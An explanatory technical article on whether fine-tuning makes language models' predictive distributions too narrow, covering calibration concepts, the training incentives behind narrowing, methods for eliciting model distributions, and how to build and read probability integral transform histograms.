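# Are Fine-Tuned Language Models' Predictive Distributions Too Narrow?

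## What it means for a model's predictions to be too narrow

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what text comes next, and people use such models to estimate quantities that nobody knows for certain. The model's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, whether it states them or its behaviour implies them. That distribution is too narrow if outcomes it treats as unlikely happen more often than it predicts. Developers build a chat model in stages. In the later stages, known as *fine-tuning*, they train it to give answers that people prefer or that pass a check. Several research groups have linked these later stages to distributions that are too narrow.

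*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions, such as how large the world's silver supply shortfall would be in 2025, in millions of ounces. The models could search an archive of older news articles, and then had to give a range that would contain the true figure with 90% probability. A well-calibrated model's ranges would have contained about 90% of the true values. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1%.

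So the ranges were too narrow to contain the true values as often as they should have. We can't tell from this result whether fine-tuning narrowed them, because Qin and Andriushchenko had no untuned versions of the same models to compare.

### How training shapes the probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is then a product, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write out as

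p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

with one factor for each of the answer's *T* tokens.

A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For each token, the training penalty is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The expected penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose 70% of texts continue a phrase with "heads" and 30% with "tails". A model that puts probability *q* on "heads" and 1 − *q* on "tails" has an expected penalty of −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7.

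*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on example prompts and answers, using the same penalty as before. The penalty still favors predictions that match the frequencies in the training text, but that text is now the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes one version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model, whose SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models. If the examples vary little, a model that imitates them faithfully will make narrow predictions too.

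*Preference fine-tuning* changes the penalty itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) often follows. It rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a program that passes its tests, so it uses no preferences. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains a common method for this kind of training, in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt and answers with a reward above the group's average become more probable.

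Rewarding single answers creates a different incentive from the log loss. In the 70/30 case, suppose the model gets one point for each correct answer. The expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is largest at *q* = 1, so the best policy is to always answer "heads". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, make the same point about single-answer rewards in general. This argument describes an incentive, and real training may stop well short of the extreme, partly because developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The argument also doesn't establish what happens to the probabilities the model states when asked, since it covers only which answer the model gives.

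### Stated, token-level and sampled distributions

We can look for a model's predictive distribution in three places. The *stated distribution* is the probabilities or ranges the model writes in its answer. The *token-level distribution* is the probabilities it computes for the next token, which users rarely see. The *sampled distribution* is how often each answer appears when someone runs the same prompt many times.

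A model's stated probabilities can differ widely from how often it gives each answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write down the probabilities for a fair coin, and it answered close to 50/50. They then asked it 200 times for a single flip, and it gave one side about 97.5% of the time. They compared both results with a fair coin using the *total variation distance*, which is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. For the repeated flips, the distance was ½(|0.975 − 0.5| + |0.025 − 0.5|) = 0.475, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a fair coin. For the written probabilities it was 0.020, which may be noise because the researchers measured it on 200 computer-generated draws from those probabilities.

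Other models are even more biased. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, got heads from Llama 3 in all 660 flips they ran at temperatures from 0 to 1. People also favor heads, but less strongly. About 80% of the coin-flip sequences they make up start with heads.

*Temperature* (*T*) is a setting that controls how token probabilities are turned into sampled answers. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1, samples follow the model's own probabilities. At *T* = 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31, and at *T* = 0 the software always picks the most likely token. A sampled distribution can therefore be narrow just because the temperature was set low. That does not explain the coin flips, which were also skewed at *T* = 1.

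Token probabilities can also be too spread out. Arabi and colleagues told a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005. The model put a token probability of 0.678 on heads, spreading its probability over both sides when nearly all of it belonged on tails. A gap between the distribution a model can describe and the one it produces is therefore evidence of narrowness only if the one it produces is narrower.

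If the model answers immediately with a single token, sampled at temperature 1 without any filtering, the token-level and sampled distributions match. They differ when the model reasons first. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability of the final token then depends on the preceding reasoning, which varies from run to run.

Repetition is not always a fault. If a model assigns 70% probability to one candidate and is asked for its best guess, it should name that candidate every time. The distribution of its sampled answers has to match some outside frequency only if the task calls for a random draw, or if someone intends to treat how often an answer appears as the model's confidence in it.

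### Calibration, sharpness and underdispersion

A model is *calibrated* when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many predictions together. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell beforehand which of its answers will be wrong.

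*Sharpness* is how concentrated a predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) describe the usual aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, and one of their examples shows why calibration comes first. In it, the outcome is the sum of a signal and noise, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

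- A forecaster who sees the signal centres a normal distribution with variance 1 on it. The 90% range is about 3.3 units wide and catches the outcome 90% of the time.
- A forecaster who cannot see the signal uses mean 0 and variance 2. The range is about 4.7 units wide and also catches 90%. This forecast is calibrated but less sharp.
- A forecaster who sees the signal but gets its sign backwards uses the same variance as the first. The range is again 3.3 units wide, and it catches the outcome only about 54% of the time.

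The first and last of these ranges have the same width, but only one is too narrow, because whether a range is wide enough depends on the errors the forecaster makes. Widening the backwards forecaster's range to about 7.4 units would restore 90% coverage, but correcting the sign would do so with a range of only 3.3 units.

The backwards forecaster's distributions are *underdispersed*, meaning that outcomes fall in their tails more often than the predicted probabilities imply. If outcomes fall there less often than predicted, the distributions are *overdispersed*. Gneiting and Ranjan give an exact criterion based on the probability integral transform, which is the predictive cumulative probability at the value that occurred. The transform's variance is 1/12 for a calibrated forecaster, and a higher variance means underdispersion.

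### Three realities to compare with

Researchers use three kinds of comparison to judge whether a model's predictions are too narrow for the world. In the first, the question has one true value, as the silver question does. A single question of this kind can't show that a range was too narrow, because a good 90% range misses one time in ten, so researchers have to look at many questions together. The right width also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read the final industry figures should give a very tight range.

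For a *known random process*, such as a coin or a die, the correct distribution is available in advance, so a tester can compare the model's predictions with it directly, one prompt at a time. Statisticians call the uncertainty in such a process *aleatoric* because more information would not reduce it, and they call uncertainty that more information would remove *epistemic*.

The remaining comparison is with a *human population*. If 60% of people choose one option and 40% the other, and neither is correct, a model meant to represent them should reproduce that split. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets of human responses, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. It found that fine-tuned models did better than base models on questions where people largely agree, and worse on questions where people divide. Concentrating probability on the most common answer makes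 a model's predictions match a near-unanimous group more closely, but a divided group less closely.

### Why "less varied" does not mean "too narrow"

Much of the research on fine-tuning compares a tuned model with its base model and reports a loss of variety. Concluding that the tuned model is too narrow requires assuming that the base model's predictions had the right spread, and often they did not.

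Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested that spread on long passages of text. They compared a model's *entropy*, the average negative log probability of text it generates itself, with its log loss, the same average over text that people wrote. In a calibrated model the two are equal. In base models the entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the passage went on, because each odd token becomes part of the text that the model continues from. These models' predictions were too spread out, so some narrowing would have been a correction. Fine-tuning lowered the entropy, and in the largest models it fell below the log loss, though the effect of model size varied between model families. The comparison also uses human text in general, which is not quite what an assistant's developers want it to imitate.

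Variety also falls when a model stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 at each stage of its training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, first among all 16 and then among only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained when they compared only correct answers, so nearly all the lost variety had been in errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, 83.4% of the loss remained, so the correct answers themselves had become less varied. Even this does not establish underdispersion, because there is no standard for how varied correct answers should be.

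### Two questions, four combinations

A model's predictions can therefore be too narrow or not, whether or not fine-tuning narrowed them. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Fine-tuning narrowed the distribution | Fine-tuning did not narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Too narrow for the world** | Asked to flip a fair coin, the base model gives heads in 55% of runs and the tuned model in 97%. | The base model's 90% ranges contain 65% of true values. The tuned model's ranges are equally wide and also contain 65%. |
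| **Not too narrow for the world** | The base model gets a sum wrong in 40% of runs. The tuned model gives the right answer every time. | In a population, 60% of voters favour a policy. Both models put the figure at 60%. |

In the top row, a base model's predictions may already be too narrow and fine-tuning may narrow them further, in which case it explains only part of the problem.

A tester can place a model in a row by comparing its predictions with reality, but placing it in a column requires comparing it with its base model, using the same questions and the same method of reading off the probabilities. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but used stated distributions for tuned ones, because those were more accurate for tuned models. A difference between the two groups may therefore come partly from the method.

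Most of the columns cannot be filled in for the best-known commercial models. Jang and colleagues tested tuned versions of several but had no matching base models, so they compared base and tuned versions directly on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's report on the much older GPT-4 did show how RLHF changed the model's calibration.

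## How to obtain a probability distribution from a language model

To obtain a distribution from a model, testers choose the questions, fix the prompt and sampling settings, collect the answers and turn them into numbers. Each step can make the distribution look narrower or wider than it is. Testers also count refusals and unusable answers.

### Choosing questions the model has not memorized

A model that has memorized the true value, 4,812, can give a narrow range, such as 4,800 to 4,820, that contains it. Enough questions with memorized answers would raise the model's *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside its ranges, and hide any overconfidence on questions where it has to estimate.

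One remedy is to ask about events from after the end of the model's training text, but that date is hard to determine. *OracleProto* (2026) warns that a model may know about events after its developer's stated cutoff. The stated cutoff can also be too late. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training text of OLMo-2, an open model, and found no documents from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee after November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

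Web search also leaks later information to the model. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions with known outcomes and found that later information got past them often enough to inflate forecasting scores substantially. Telling the model to ignore recent events doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), the model may leave those events out of its reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) lists such leakage among the main reasons to be cautious about claims that models forecast as well as people.

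Instead of future events, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross et al., 2025) uses 178 statistics computed from datasets on salaries, company finance and health. Most describe subgroups defined by random conditions. One is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Probably nobody has published that number, but a model can work toward it from related facts. The "true" values are themselves estimates from finite samples, so a very narrow range can miss one slightly without being wrong.

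Questions about coins and dice need none of these precautions.

### Fixing the prompt and the settings

The prompt has to specify which uncertainty the model should report. Adults' weights differ by tens of kilograms, but a well-informed forecaster may know a group's average weight to within a few kilograms. If a model reports the spread between people when the question is about the average, its ranges will be far too wide, and the test will miss any overconfidence. Renda and colleagues explicitly warn against this mix-up in their prompts.

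The wording of the question also affects the result. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 12 answers to each trivia question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and measured how well disagreement among the answers separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When all 12 answers came from one wording, the base model scored 87.5 and the chat model 79.2. With two answers from each of six paraphrases, the scores were 88.1 and 83.6, so nearly half of the gap had come from using a single wording. This score measures ranking, so it can't show whether either distribution had the right width.

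Like temperature, the *top-p* setting changes the sampled distribution. It keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches *p*, and discards the rest, so a top-p of 1 discards nothing. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 32% and 8%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third and rescales the others to about 65% and 35%.

### Six ways to elicit a distribution

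| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A range at a stated confidence | A model that follows the instruction | Where the probability lies inside the range, and how it divides between the two sides outside |
| Five quantiles | Five numbers in ascending order | The shape beyond the outermost two |
| A named distribution with parameters | A model that knows how the parameters work | Beliefs with two peaks, or any other shape not on offer |
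| Probabilities for listed options | A complete list without overlaps | Answers that are not on the list |
| Token probabilities | Access to them, and answers that one token settles | Tokens the developer does not report, and the effect of reasoning first |
| Repeated answers | Many separate runs | Rare answers |

The simplest method is to ask the model for a range, often with a best guess. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), for example, asked for a point estimate and a 95% range. It is easy to check whether the outcome falls within the range, but when it falls outside, the range doesn't show how little probability the model assigned to it.

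A named distribution contains much more information, but it is easier to get badly wrong. Renda and colleagues offered a choice of normal, lognormal and beta distributions. The lognormal takes its parameters on a logarithmic scale, so if a model enters 30 for a median of 30 dollars, the resulting distribution has a median of about 10 trillion dollars. If the spread is also small, this notation error looks like extreme overconfidence. The format made little difference in their comparison of two OpenAI models, though they explained this mistake and how to avoid it in their prompt.

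### Turning five quantiles into a distribution

An example in Renda and colleagues' quantile prompt gives an average home price, in thousands of dollars. The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are 280, 350, 420, 520 and 680. These fix five points on the *cumulative distribution* F(x), the probability that the true value is x or less. The easiest way to fill the gaps is with straight lines. For a price of 470,

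F(470) = 0.50 + 0.25 × (470 − 420)/(520 − 420) = 0.625.

The forecasting platform Metaculus recommends this method for forecasts submitted through its software interface, with a small uniform component added so that the curve never goes flat. Its standard format has 200 steps, each holding at most 20% of the probability. Converting a very confident answer to that format therefore makes it wider.

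Drawing straight lines between the five points leaves the outer 10% of the distribution undefined. The R package *distfromq* (Ray and Gerding, 2024) fills in each tail from the two nearest quantiles. If the upper tail is normal, its standard deviation is (680 − 520)/(1.645 − 0.674) ≈ 165 and its mean is 680 − 1.645 × 165 ≈ 409, where 0.674 and 1.645 are the 75th and 95th percentiles of a standard normal distribution. The probability of a price above 900 is then about 0.1%. A lognormal tail through the same two points gives 0.4%, and the much heavier Cauchy tail gives 2.3%. None of these probabilities was in the model's answer. A tester who needs them can repeat the analysis with different tails. Counting only how many outcomes fall beyond the outermost quantiles avoids the problem.

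Models sometimes give the same value for several quantiles. If a model gives 420 for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, *distfromq* puts 50% of the probability on exactly 420. That may be right when the quantity is a small whole number, but for a house price the repeated value more likely reflects rounding.

### Reading probabilities from inside the model

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used estimation questions that a model can answer with a power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They took the 20 most likely first tokens from GPT-4o-mini, rescaled the probabilities of the integers to sum to one, and added integers in order of probability until the total passed 90%. The resulting ranges contained 85% of the true answers. When they asked the same model to state 90% ranges, those contained 63%, so how overconfident the model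 appears depends heavily on the method. However, the token-based ranges scored worse at the 90% level on a measure that counts both width and misses.

The method works well for exponents because the first token usually determines the answer. It works poorly for ordinary numbers in models that write one digit at a time, where a first token of "4" could begin 4, 48 or 4,812. Epstein and colleagues could apply it to only one of the three main commercial models they studied, because the developers of the others did not release enough token probabilities.

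In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) estimated Llama-2-7B's predictive distribution from its *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing text. They gave the model series of numbers to continue, recorded its activations before it wrote anything, and drew 100 continuations of each series. Then they trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict seven quantiles of those draws from the activations alone. For each quantile level τ and predicted value *q*, the training penalty for a draw *y* was τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* was above *q* and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if it was below. At τ = 0.95, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large when *q* is too low as when it is too high, so the best *q* has 5% of the draws above it.

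On new artificial series, the probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's draws. Coverage was lower when the test data differed more from the training data. A probe trained on real series reached 82.1% on datasets it had not seen, but one trained only on artificial series reached 67.7% on real ones. These percentages are shares of the model's own draws, so if the model's distribution is too narrow for real outcomes, even a perfect probe would reproduce that error. The method also needs the model's weights and many draws for training. Piskorz and colleagues say each architecture needs its own probe. Fine-tuning may also change how activations relate to answers, so it would be safest to train separate probes for a base model and its tuned version.

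### How many answers to draw

If a model gives an answer with true probability *p*, the share of *n* separate runs that produce it has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.7 and 50 runs, this is √(0.21/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take 2,100 runs. The difference between a base and a tuned model, with 50 runs each, has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 15 points on a single question could easily be noise. Averaging over many questions reduces the standard error.

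A small sample can make a distribution look narrower than it is, because it often misses rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% will be absent from 50 runs about 60% of the time, and it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testers also have to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose ten runs produce "USA" four times, "The United States" three times and "Canada" three times. The top answer has 40% if testers count by wording and 70% if they count by meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Cox and colleagues describe, measures the spread after grouping answers by meaning. It is calculated as −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where *c* runs over the groups. Here grouping lowers the entropy from 1.09 to 0.61. Grouping matters when comparing base and tuned models because fine-tuning may reduce variation in wording without reducing variation in meaning. Cox and colleagues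 point out that answers can be partly similar, but grouping requires counting them as either the same or different.

### Recording refusals and invalid answers

Some replies will be refusals, and others will contain quantiles out of order, probabilities that do not sum to 100%, or the wrong units. Renda and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 8B from their analysis because mistakes about units made its average error orders of magnitude larger than other models'.

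Discarding bad replies without reporting them can distort a comparison between models. If 100 runs of a base model give 30 "yes", 20 "no" and 50 unusable replies, 60% of the usable replies are "yes", but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on what the unusable ones would have been. If the tuned model gives 59 "yes", 40 "no" and one unusable reply, its range is only 59% to 60%. It's best to report the number of invalid replies for each model, and to decide before looking at the results how to repair them, for example by rescaling probabilities that sum to 98%.

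### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Testers often show the model an answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that the model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions, placing each of the four options in turn either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the token probability of "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

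Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points respectively. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. In the percentage version, the prompt also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the wording may explain part of that difference.

Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one is correct. The total averaged roughly 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user. These numbers must be rescaled to form a distribution, which can change whether the model's predictions seem too narrow. For example, confidences of 90%, 60%, 50% and 50% become 36%, 24%, 20% and 20%, so a model that seemed very sure of the first option now has a broad distribution.

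### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Chat models normally receive text in a *chat template*, which marks the user and assistant turns, while base models receive plain text. Comparing the two in their usual formats therefore changes both the training and the format. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the tuned models with and without the template and read the token probabilities of the four answer options. They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were correct. It averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models in plain text, and 0.22 for the tuned models with the template. Most of the increase came from fine-tuning, which here includes everything the developers did after the base model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

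Base models often need a few worked examples in the prompt before they answer in the right format. Giving the fine-tuned model the same examples is fairer, because otherwise they become another difference between the two models. It also helps to vary the order of the examples, which Cox and colleagues note can change accuracy considerably even in very large models. Temperature, top-p and the number of runs should also be the same for both models.

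The draws should also come from separate runs. When a model writes many draws in one reply, earlier draws can influence later ones. For instance, the model can add tails to balance a run of heads. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models by requesting 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions, first in one reply and then in 1,000 separate calls. The median model passed a statistical test of fit on 7% of the distributions when it gave all the values in one reply, but 10 of the 11 models passed on none with separate calls.

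*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found other faults in lists. Models often wrote the wrong number of values, and when a list was meant to follow a normal distribution, its first value always fell within a very small range. Picking one value at random from a long list may not help much, according to *Failure to Mix* (2025). *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning somewhat biased separate draws, and that this bias carried over to lists. A comparison based only on lists could not separate that bias from the model's tendency to balance its earlier values.

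## How to build and read a probability integral transform histogram

A histogram of the *probability integral transform* (PIT) shows where the true values fell in a model's predictive distributions for many questions. Coverage checks only one range at a time. The 79.1% coverage in *QuantSightBench*, for instance, shows that too many true values fell outside the 90% ranges. A PIT histogram would also show whether most of those values were too high or too low, and whether 50% ranges would have failed as badly.

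### The transform, and why it should be uniform

The transform of a true value *y* is u = F(y), where F is the model's cumulative distribution for that question. So u is the percentile of the true value in that distribution, written as a fraction. In the home-price example, a true average price of 470 gives u = F(470) = 0.625.

Suppose the outcome Y really does follow F, and F is continuous and always rising. For any *p* between 0 and 1, let F⁻¹(p) be the value below which F puts probability *p*. Then u is at most *p* exactly when Y is at most F⁻¹(p), so

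P(u ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

This is the definition of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The result doesn't depend on the units or the shape of F, so a tester can pool the u values from questions about prices, body weights and silver.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) trace the transform back at least to Pearson in 1933, and credit Dawid (1984) and Diebold and colleagues (1998) with proposing it as a check on forecasts. They recommend using it with measures of sharpness, because they found that very different forecasters can all produce a flat histogram.

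### From 200 answers to a histogram

Suppose every outcome follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecaster gets the mean right but uses a standard deviation of 0.5. If the outcome is 0.9, then u = Φ(0.9/0.5) = Φ(1.8) = 0.96, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The correct forecast would have given Φ(0.9) = 0.82. The forecaster's mistake moves every u value closer to 0 or 1.

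After computing u for each question, the tester sorts the values into bins of equal width. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 200 questions and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster should have about 20 outcomes in each bin. The count in any one bin has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4, so counts of 16 or 24 are unremarkable. About a third of calibrated forecasters' histograms will even have at least one bin below 12 or above 28. Using 20 bins shows more detail but is noisier, since the expected count per bin falls to 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.

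The table shows the counts to expect from 200 questions. The upper half of the scale mirrors the lower half.

| PIT value | Calibrated forecaster | Standard deviation half the right size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20 | 10 |

The first bin holds every outcome below the forecaster's 10th percentile, which is 0.5 × (−1.282) = −0.641. A standard normal outcome falls below that point 26% of the time, and the same share falls in the top bin. With 200 questions, each of these bins should hold about 52 outcomes, compared with 20 if the forecaster were calibrated. That gap is more than seven standard deviations, so 200 questions are more than enough to detect an error of this size.

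The histogram shows coverage directly. The eight inner bins correspond to the 80% range, and in this example they contain only 48% of outcomes. With 20 bins, the 18 inner ones correspond to the 90% range, which here runs from −0.82 to 0.82 and contains about 59% of outcomes.

Checking several ranges can reveal errors that a single range misses. Gneiting and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a site in the US Pacific Northwest, with 5,136 forecasts from each. For one of them, a standard time-series method, the 90% ranges contained 90.4% of outcomes, but the 50% ranges contained 55.6%, so the middle of its distributions was too wide.

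### Reading the shape

A U-shaped histogram, like the one in the table, usually means that the distributions are too narrow. If they are too wide, outcomes collect in the middle and form a hump. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, each outer tenth would hold about 0.5% of outcomes. A U can be much more pronounced than a hump, because an outer bin can hold several times its expected share but can't fall below zero.

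If the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the histogram slopes. A forecaster with the right standard deviation but a mean half a standard deviation too high would have 22% of outcomes in the lowest tenth and 4% in the highest. A histogram can be both sloped and U-shaped, with both ends too full and one fuller than the other.

Several numbers can summarize the histogram's shape, but each loses information. The variance of u, which Gneiting and Ranjan use to define underdispersion, is about 0.148 in the worked example, well above the 1/12 (0.083) of a calibrated forecaster. But a constant bias lowers this variance by pushing the values of u toward one end. If a forecaster has the right standard deviation but its mean is one unit off, the variance of u is about 0.056, and the forecaster would count as overdispersed. The variance is best read together with the histogram.

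*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) uses the entropy of the bin shares, scaled so that a flat histogram scores 1. With ten bins, the worked example scores 0.89, which sounds close to perfect even though the forecaster's 90% ranges contain only 59% of outcomes. Entropy also can't distinguish a U-shaped histogram from a hump-shaped one. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) describes a measure that is easier to interpret, the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all confidence levels. In the worked example, this gap is about 20 percentage points.

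For a formal test, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) folds the scale at the forecaster's median, so each value measures only how far the outcome fell from it. The test statistic is the largest gap between stated and actual coverage at any level. With *N* independent questions, a gap above √(ln(2/α)/(2N)) is significant at level α. For 200 questions and α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.096. The largest gap in the worked example is 0.32, where an 83% range contains only 50% of outcomes. Folding discards the direction of the errors, so it's still worth checking the unfolded histogram for a slope.

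### When the shape misleads

A U-shaped histogram can also come from errors in the forecast mean that change sign between questions. Suppose the forecaster uses the correct standard deviation of 1, but the mean is one unit too high on half the questions and one unit too low on the rest. Each outer tenth of the histogram then holds 20% of outcomes. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, therefore treats such a histogram as a measure of spread only when bias is small.

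These forecasts are underdispersed, but correcting their means would be better than widening the distributions, as with the forecaster who gets the signal's sign backwards. If the errors follow a pattern, separate histograms for different groups of questions can reveal it. On the questions where the mean is too high, the histogram slopes downward, with 39% of outcomes in the lowest tenth and 1% in the highest.

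If a tuned model's histogram has a deeper U than its base model's, fine-tuning may have narrowed the distributions, or it may have made the central estimates worse without changing the widths. Reporting the average width of the ranges next to the histogram helps to separate the two explanations.

Errors can also cancel out and leave the histogram flat. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example from Hamill (2001) in which a forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's mean is half a unit too high, another's is half a unit too low, and the third has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. About 22%, 4% and 5% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the students' respective predictive distributions, and these average about 10%. The combined histogram is almost perfectly flat, though none of the students is calibrated.

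Errors in width alone can cancel in the same way. If the standard deviation should be 1 on every question but is 0.75 on half of them and 1.45 on the other half, the expected counts from 200 questions lie between 17 and 22 in every bin. Renda and colleagues found that language models were overconfident on company finance and health statistics but underconfident on salaries, so pooling the three subjects would hide part of the problem. It helps to draw a histogram for each subject, and another for the questions on which the model was most confident.

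Even a truly calibrated forecaster may be of little use. A forecaster who cannot see the signal and gives the same wide distribution every time has a flat histogram. So would a model that answered every question about a subgroup's average weight with the spread of averages across all subgroups. Dirkson and Buehner (*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, 2025) complain that weather centres still treat flat histograms as proof of the right spread, although researchers have documented that flatness is necessary but not sufficient.

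The sampling errors given so far assume the questions are independent. Forecasting questions often aren't, because one event can move many outcomes. An oil shock might push 50 prices above their forecasts, and the histogram would slope even if each forecast had been reasonable. If the shock raised some quantities and lowered others, the histogram would be U-shaped.

Correlation between related questions can greatly increase the sampling error. Suppose the 200 questions form 20 groups of ten, and within a group the correlation between two outcomes landing in a given bin is 0.3. The variance of the bin's count is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and its standard deviation is about 8 instead of 4, so a count of 32 would no longer be surprising. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applied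 settings for this reason. A tester can get more realistic error bars by resampling whole groups of related questions.

### Repeated draws, whole numbers and stated quantiles

When the predictive distribution consists of repeated answers, the tester can use a *rank histogram*. Weather forecasters developed it for *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts from many runs of a weather model. The tester sorts the answers and finds the true value's rank among them. With nine answers there are ten possible ranks, from below all nine to above all nine. If the true value behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, each rank has a probability of 1/10. In the worked example, the outcome would fall below all nine draws from the narrow distribution 24% of the time and above all nine another 24% of the time.

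If a model writes all nine answers in one reply and the later values stay close to the first, the histogram will have a U shape even if the first was a good draw. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) reports that correlations between ensemble members and correlations over time both affect rank histograms of weather forecasts.

Sampled answers from a language model are often round numbers, so the true value may tie with several of them. Rainfall forecasters have the same problem when many runs predict zero. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) describes the usual solution, choosing at random among the tied ranks.

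The PIT has a similar adjustment for outcomes that can only be whole numbers. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% to zero, one and two hurricanes. F(y) can then only be 0.3, 0.8 or 1, and the histogram can't be flat however good the forecasts are. The *randomised PIT* is

u = F(y⁻) + V × (F(y) − F(y⁻)),

where F(y⁻) is the probability of a value below *y*, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If one hurricane occurs, u falls at random between 0.3 and 0.8. For a calibrated forecaster this restores uniformity. To keep the result from depending on the random draw, the tester can instead divide the question's single count equally among the five bins between 0.3 and 0.8.

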